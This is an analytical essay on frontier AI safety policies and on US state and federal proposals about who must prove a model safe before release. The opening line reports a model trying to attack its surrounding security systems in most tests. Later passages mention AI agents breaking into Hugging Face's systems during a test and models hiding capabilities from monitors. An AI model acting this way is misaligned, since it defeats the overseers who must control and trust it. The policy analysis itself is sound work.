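The company also tested whether the model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of tests.

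### Anthropic's 2026 thresholds and the end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's current policy separates two weapons thresholds. CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons and is close to the threshold that led to ASL-3. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do far more damage. Anthropic acknowledged in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

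The two statements are compatible, because a model might speed up experts' work on known weapons without enabling anyone to create a new one. But distinguishing the two takes judgment, and a mistake would be serious. Anthropic had strengthened safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on the basis of doubt, but it was confident enough to conclude that Mythos 5 did not meet a threshold that is much harder to test.

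Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, also changed the consequences of crossing a threshold. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and the world could become less safe. It now relies more on published plans for improving its safeguards and on regular risk reports.

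That argument is reasonable for one company in a race, but it weakens the precautionary rule. A promise to apply stronger safeguards works only if the company has them, and the pause pledge covered the case where it did not. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of company policies, so other developers may face the same pressure to weaken theirs.

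### Buffers in compute and time

A model can gain abilities between tests, so several of these policies require new tests after a set amount of growth. The table shows how the rules have varied.

| Policy | Growth that triggers new tests | Distance to keep from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Four times the effective compute, or three months | Six times the effective compute |
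| OpenAI, December 2023 | Twice the effective compute | No fixed figure |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | "Adequate" |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | "Sufficiently far" |

Anthropic's first version shows how the two columns work together. If a model only just passes its tests, it should take six times as much effective compute to produce the dangerous ability. The company must test again before effective compute has grown fourfold, when compute would still have to grow by another half before the model became dangerous. If the company trained a model with eight times the compute before testing again, the model could pass the threshold without the company noticing.

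The time limits cover improvements that need little extra computation, such as better prompts and tools. Anthropic doubled its limit to six months because it found the three-month limit led to rushed testing. That is a fair reason, since a poor test every three months may reveal less than a good one every six. But the company also replaced the sixfold distance with a phrase that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped the rule about doubling and instead linked tests mainly to planned releases and major model changes.

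OpenAI has since accepted the EU code's six-monthly review of model reports, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. In late 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also suggested that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that they would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Perplexity tends to improve steadily as models grow, so a company could use it as a warning before a specific ability appears. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

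### DeepSeek's margin for public downloads

The Chinese company DeepSeek became popular by letting anyone download its models. On 3 December 2026 it published conditions for doing so in future, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). Under the policy, DeepSeek rates each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

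The Russian business magazine Inc. Russia (2026) describes three levels of model capability. An L1 model is weaker in the relevant area than the strongest downloadable models. An L2 model equals or beats those models but is weaker than the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. L2 models need a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee. An L3 model equals or beats the best closed models in at least one dangerous area.

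DeepSeek may withhold the weights of an L3 model unless its analysis shows a safety margin, documented internally. Exame defines the margin as the gap between the risk remaining after safeguards and the level the company considers unacceptable. If DeepSeek cannot show a margin, it can delay the download, offer a different model or limit some abilities. It could still sell access through its own website, because it approves downloads and website access separately. It will also test models intended for download with its online filters switched off, since those filters would not protect a copy on someone else's computer.

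This is the closest any of these companies has come to SB 1047's original idea that a developer must show a margin before gaining more freedom. It also applies the strictest test to an irreversible step. But the policy does not specify how large the margin must be. The Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026) quotes DeepSeek as acknowledging that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgment and an emerging international discussion.

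The levels also depend on what competitors have released. If a model scores 72 on a cyberattack test when the best closed model scores 70, it is at L3. If the best closed model scores 90 a year later and the best downloadable one scores 80, a new model that scores 72 is at L1, although it could do just as much damage. The argument for this approach is that withholding a model achieves little when people can already download a stronger one. This argument holds only if the stronger model was safe to publish. Otherwise, the accepted level of danger could rise with each release, as it can with medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices.

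DeepSeek has not said it will close any particular model, and it still considers open weights valuable for research, competition and independent safety checks. But the policy is a marked change. A year earlier, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized the company for releasing a model without mentioning any safety tests. DeepSeek may have run some, since South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* had reported that it assessed frontier risks internally.

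### Safety cases during training

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring evidence at an earlier stage. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI calls a safety case an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models grow, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

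In November OpenAI went further. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company now uses a safety-case process throughout training and requires stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended. OpenAI accepts that this slows its releases but says it makes the company more confident about proceeding safely.

The timing avoids part of the catch-22 that opponents saw in SB 1047, because a developer that wants to continue a training run already has a partly trained model to test, though it must still predict what the next stage will add. The argument has also shifted from what the model cannot do to whether it will behave safely and whether the developer can stop it if it does not.

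### What precaution cost

Anthropic described the extra computation for its ASL-3 filters as moderate and admitted that the filters might sometimes block legitimate questions. OpenAI faced greater disruption in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release, and "great cost and delays" to frontier research. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

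The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it watched. If the company's total computing power were fixed, that activity would have to shrink by about a sixth. Astra's monitors can also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI paused training in response to a security incident as well as the evidence about Astra, so the pause was only partly a precaution. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the intrusion until a week later, which is one reason it added more monitoring. The rating itself led to a narrower set of measures, such as monitoring all use of Astra with tools.

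Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra all reached customers, so the precautionary ratings delayed or restricted products without stopping them. The rule has therefore been manageable so far for companies that had safeguards ready or could build them within weeks. The burden would be much greater if a company had to abandon a finished model.

### Whether the thresholds moved

Anthropic and OpenAI kept to their capability thresholds fairly well, although critics suspect that companies relax their rules as their models get close to the limits. Anthropic applied ASL-3 when its evidence became ambiguous, and OpenAI gave Astra the highest rating under a definition it had published more than a year earlier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, had described the Critical threshold for cybersecurity as sounding extremely high, but Astra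 reached it.

The duties attached to the thresholds were less stable. About a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It had also dropped a promise to define the next safety level before training a model that needed ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticized the company's handling of its commitments as Claude Opus 4 triggered the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's security measures were still much stronger than before, and in its announcement the company named insider threats as an area for improvement.

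In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in its safety framework and planned to address it through its terms of use instead (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the competitor.

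The same framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. The company could reply that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating and had specified those controls at once. Later that month, it announced that it would revise the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The practical requirements became stricter in this case, because OpenAI extended its monitoring to training runs it had not previously watched.

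### How far outsiders could check

Outsiders have the most reason to check a company's finding that its model is below a threshold, because that finding lets the company avoid extra costs. A company that cannot rule out a danger takes on those costs, so it has little reason to say so falsely, although a frightening claim can also advertise how powerful a model is. Anthropic's findings that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 and that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 therefore deserve more scrutiny than its doubts about Claude Opus 4.

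They are also harder to verify. Once OpenAI reports the flaws, the developers of the software that Astra attacked can confirm that they are real, but nobody can check the absence of a weapons capability that way. Companies also have good reasons to keep the details of biological tests secret. DeepSeek's margin will be an internal document, and Chinese companies have published little so far. Actualno cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6 percent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers.

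Outsiders may not even know who makes the assessment. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will see internal material such as source code, training data and unfinished models. Transluce will also receive safety-case documents. The first assessments concern how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, so they do not directly re-examine its capability ratings.

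Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. He also objected that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI said it had to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the removal affects its conclusions.

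## Who must prove what in current and proposed US law

A company's own rule about inconclusive tests is binding only if a law gives it force. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none currently requires a developer to rule out a dangerous capability before releasing a model. All three require disclosure, and Illinois also requires an audit. Newer proposals would let a government stop a dangerous model, though most would require the government to produce the evidence.

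### Disclosure under California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for their frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. The framework describes the company's thresholds for "catastrophic risk", its safeguards and its use of outside evaluators, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

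A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

SB 53 lets a developer choose its own thresholds but requires it to follow the framework it publishes. If a company's framework promises to add safeguards whenever the company cannot rule out a capability, the company is legally bound to do so. It can later weaken that promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.

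The Attorney General enforces California's *SB 53* by seeking civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Legislature's digest of the bill. The state therefore has to prove that the company broke its framework, misled the public or neglected another duty, and evidence that the model might be dangerous is not enough.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach because legislators who act too early may entrench poor rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 leaves risk management to companies because they have much of the expertise, and it gives officials ways to check their claims and gather evidence for later laws. But officials will learn little if the reporting requirements are narrow. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that companies must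 disclose only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Campaigners want a lower reporting threshold that would include events like the 2026 hackings by AI agents.

### The ban that New York removed

New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if the release would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it.

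Developers also had to adopt safeguards against such a risk. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, notes that developers had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests, where reasonably possible. Those records would have helped the state prove its case.

Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the act gave the state's attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. The attorney general would have had considerable discretion over which companies to sue, but a court would have decided whether a company had broken the law. The vagueness of "unreasonable risk" was a better objection, because New York's judges had no earlier AI cases to guide them.

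Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban and an annual audit. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended act closely follows SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new state office can write further rules, including on reporting and publication, but Cooley describes the amended act as focused on transparency, without prescriptive limits on deployment.

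### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois became the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act's definition of catastrophic risk begins with "foreseeable and material risk", the same phrase that begins California's definition (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The main duties start on 1 January 2027 and the audits in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the Attorney General can enforce the act.

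According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, list any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must provide the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. An auditor can therefore discover that a company skipped a promised test, which the state might otherwise never have learned. But a company whose framework permits release after an inconclusive test can pass its audit and still release a dangerous model.

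California has since passed two laws on auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", auditors qualified to judge whether a model is safer than the law requires. Under the June 2026 version of SB 813, a state commission would write the standards, and an organization would have to be able to verify that a model "has achieved and will maintain a level of risk that is appropriate" given its foreseeable misuse and the severity of possible harm.

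That comes close to an exclusion standard judged by an outside auditor. But the June version created no liability solely for failing to meet a standard. A developer that could not satisfy the auditor would not get a favourable verdict, but it could still release its model.

### Federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed several plans, which differ mainly in whether the company or the government must act first. Under the 2025 bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, the company would act first by submitting its model to the Department of Energy for testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

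In September 2026 Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a "duty of care" that would require companies to design AI products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that the government might also gain power to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. Days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that companies would have to show that they had taken reasonable precautions. The commerce secretary could request proof and send government auditors to test the products.

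This would require the company to prove that it had been careful, but not that its model lacked a dangerous capability. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that the negotiators had published no text. President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules, because he considered existing powers adequate.

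Two House bills from July 2026 focus on stopping models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt dangerous deployments. Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal proposal so far. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model, but only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, such incidents include unintended AI conduct that causes at least ten deaths and a model concealing its capabilities from monitoring systems.

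Anthropic proposed a higher bar in a draft bill it was showing members of Congress in October 2026. The bill would require developers to test models, publish safety plans and submit to regular outside review, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) by the law firm Baker Botts. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, citing Politico, reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable and imminent" danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

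Even then, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model by itself. That restriction could matter because US export controls halted access to two of Anthropic's models from 12 June until the end of that month, according to a statement by Anthropic reported in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

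In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI models to aircraft and wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety". The maker of a new airliner has to show that the aircraft meets safety standards before it carries passengers, whereas under Anthropic's draft bill the government would have to show that a model was about to cause a disaster. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg, in *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, that the draft represents the framework Anthropic published in June and lets the government "block or deter dangerous deployments".

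Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which suggests that the government would bear the burden of proof. Maloy says that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release, which suggests that the burden would fall on the developer. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text.

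The plans also differ on state law. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could set stricter rules. The Senate proposal and Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on AI risks.

### California's November recommendations

On 18 November 2026 Newsom presented recommendations for new state laws, including a power for officials to order an emergency shutdown. The bill he vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards, and developers would need independent testing during training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). State standards would reverse the central choice in SB 53, which lets each company write its own thresholds.

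The state would license the auditors and might assign them to companies. At a hearing in October, Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers that hire them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes the remark and reports that developers would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical incident.

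California officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat.

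Anthropic's draft also limits intervention to imminent dangers, but it requires the government to go to court first. If a judge took ten days to decide, the model would stay on during that time under Anthropic's draft but would be off under California's recommendations. Someone could carry out an attack while the model was on, or thousands of businesses could lose a service they depend on if it was shut off over a false alarm.

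The recommendations are not binding. Legislators could introduce bills based on them from 7 December.

### One model under every rule

Suppose a developer runs a trial of whether its new model helps novices with laboratory work needed for a biological weapon. Nobody has used the model in an attack. Under the developer's framework, doubling the novices' success rate counts as serious help. From the trial, the developer estimates that the model multiplies the rate by 1.5, with a 95 percent interval from 0.8 to 2.8. The model may therefore give novices no help, or it may almost triple their success rate.

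The table applies each rule to this invented case as if it were in force, although some are only proposals.

| Rule | May the company release the model? | Who loses if the evidence stays inconclusive? | What could change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Yes, with any safeguards its framework requires | The state | Proof that the company broke its framework |
| RAISE Act as passed | Yes, unless release creates an unreasonable risk | The state | Proof that attackers could get past the safeguards |
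| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, on the same terms as SB 53 | The state | An audit showing that the company skipped promised tests |
| SB 813, June version | Yes | The company, but it loses only the favourable verdict | A larger trial with an upper bound below 2 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, after taking part in federal testing | Neither, because release does not depend on the results | Refusal to take part |
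| Senate talks | Unsettled | The company, on whether its precautions were reasonable | Records of careful testing and strong safeguards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | The federal government | A covered incident, such as the model hiding its ability from monitors |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes | The federal government | Evidence that an attack using the model is near |
| SAFE AI outline | Probably, because no danger is immediate | Not settled in the sponsors' announcement | Evidence of an immediate danger |
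| California's recommendations | Depends on the standards the state adopts | The state, if it orders an emergency halt | A standard that requires developers to exclude serious help |

The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the model if it found the deployment dangerous, so the result would depend on how officials and courts interpreted that condition.

Under Europe's code of practice, by contrast, a signatory may go ahead only after determining that the risk is acceptable. With results like these, the company would have to rely on its safeguards.

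Emergency powers are poorly suited to this case. A novice might need months to make a weapon, so they could get decisive help from a model long before any danger looked imminent. If the company had published the weights in the meantime, a shutdown order would not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

Moving the burden of proof to the company might not change the outcome either. If the trial is the only evidence, its interval implies a roughly 18 percent chance that the model at least doubles a novice's success rate. The company could then prove that the effect is smaller than a doubling under the ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not". It would fail only if the law required much greater confidence, such as 95 percent. A legislature that wants inconclusive tests to stop a release must therefore both move the burden and raise the standard of proof.

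New York's original ban shows that the wording of the threshold matters too. The state would have had to prove that the model posed an unreasonable risk, but not that it was able to give serious help. The state could have argued that an 18 percent chance of giving serious help was itself unreasonable when thousands of people might die, and a court might have agreed without deciding whether the model could help.

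### The case for putting the burden on developers

Supporters argue that developers should carry the burden of proof because they hold the information. A developer knows how it trained and tested its model and does not always share this. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote after the SB 1047 veto, makes this point about safety practices and testing before release. METR said it had only limited access for an evaluation in 2024.

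Opponents can reply that disclosure rules and auditors give the government this information without moving the burden. Those tools work for existing records but less well for a trial that nobody has run, because a company that wins when evidence is missing has little reason to pay for one. Developers also lack some of the relevant information. Intelligence agencies, for example, may know which groups are seeking a biological weapon and what is stopping them. The argument therefore supports making a developer prove what its model can do, but not what every possible attacker will do.

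Supporters also argue that a mistaken release may cause irreversible harm, while a mistaken delay only postpones benefits. This can be written as a comparison of expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *H* the expected harm from releasing it if it does, and *D* the benefit lost by delaying it if it does not. Holding the model back is better when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*

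which means

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

Suppose a delay would cost $2 billion and an attack $1 trillion. If releasing a model with the ability creates a one-in-ten chance of an attack, *H* is $100 billion, and the company should wait whenever *p* is above about 2 percent. If the chance is only one in 1,000, *H* is $1 billion, and the company should wait only when *p* is above 67 percent. In the invented case *p* is 18 percent, so the company should wait under the first assumption and release the model under the second.

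Irreversibility therefore cannot settle the argument without an estimate of how often the ability would lead to an attack. It is a stronger reason to put the burden on a developer that wants to publish a model's weights, because that developer could not correct a mistake later.

A third argument is that the burden encourages testing. Under SB 53, a company that runs fewer tests has fewer worrying results to disclose. If it had to rule out a doubling with 95 percent confidence, a small trial would usually not be enough to allow release of the model, so the company would have a reason to run a larger one. The diabetes rule had this effect on drug companies.

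But a company with the burden of proof also has a reason to design tests that find nothing, for example by prompting the model badly. The rule would reward good testing only if the company had to show that its tests could detect the ability, and if someone independent could repeat them. Saurous's remark suggests that an auditor chosen and paid by the company might not be demanding enough.

### The case against

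Companies win approval for food additives without proving that the additives are absolutely harmless, so opponents' objection that nobody can prove a negative is weak against a rule that allows reasonable doubt. A stronger objection is that AI tests may be too unreliable to support even a modest standard. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave no dependable upper limit on the capability they measured, and a longer test might not have helped. A duty to exclude a capability that tests can't reliably limit would amount to a ban.

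A legislature can avoid this by letting a developer rely on safeguards when it cannot rule out that its model has the dangerous ability. Anthropic and OpenAI released several models this way after giving them precautionary ratings. This option is less useful to a company that publishes its weights, because users can remove many safeguards from their own copies. Such a company might be unable to release its strongest models. Whether that is a fault in the rule depends on how dangerous those models are.

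The harm from delay is a more serious objection. A model that might help someone make a weapon may also help researchers develop a vaccine, and by the end of a six-month trial the model might no longer be at the frontier. Delay does less harm if the burden applies only to the doubtful function. The company in the invented case could release its model for most purposes, block detailed laboratory help with dangerous viruses, and give vetted researchers access while it ran a larger trial. Legitimate scientists who could not pass the vetting would lose the most.

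A burden of proof may favour large companies because testing has fixed costs. A $20 million evaluation would take 4 percent of the annual revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 0.1 percent for one earning $20 billion. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act partly address this by limiting their main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's framework would cover only companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

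These limits leave a gap, because a smaller company's model may be just as dangerous. New York's original act also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one, but the amendment removed that provision. A rule triggered by a model's capability would close the gap, but a small company would have to pay for tests to find out whether the rule applied to it.
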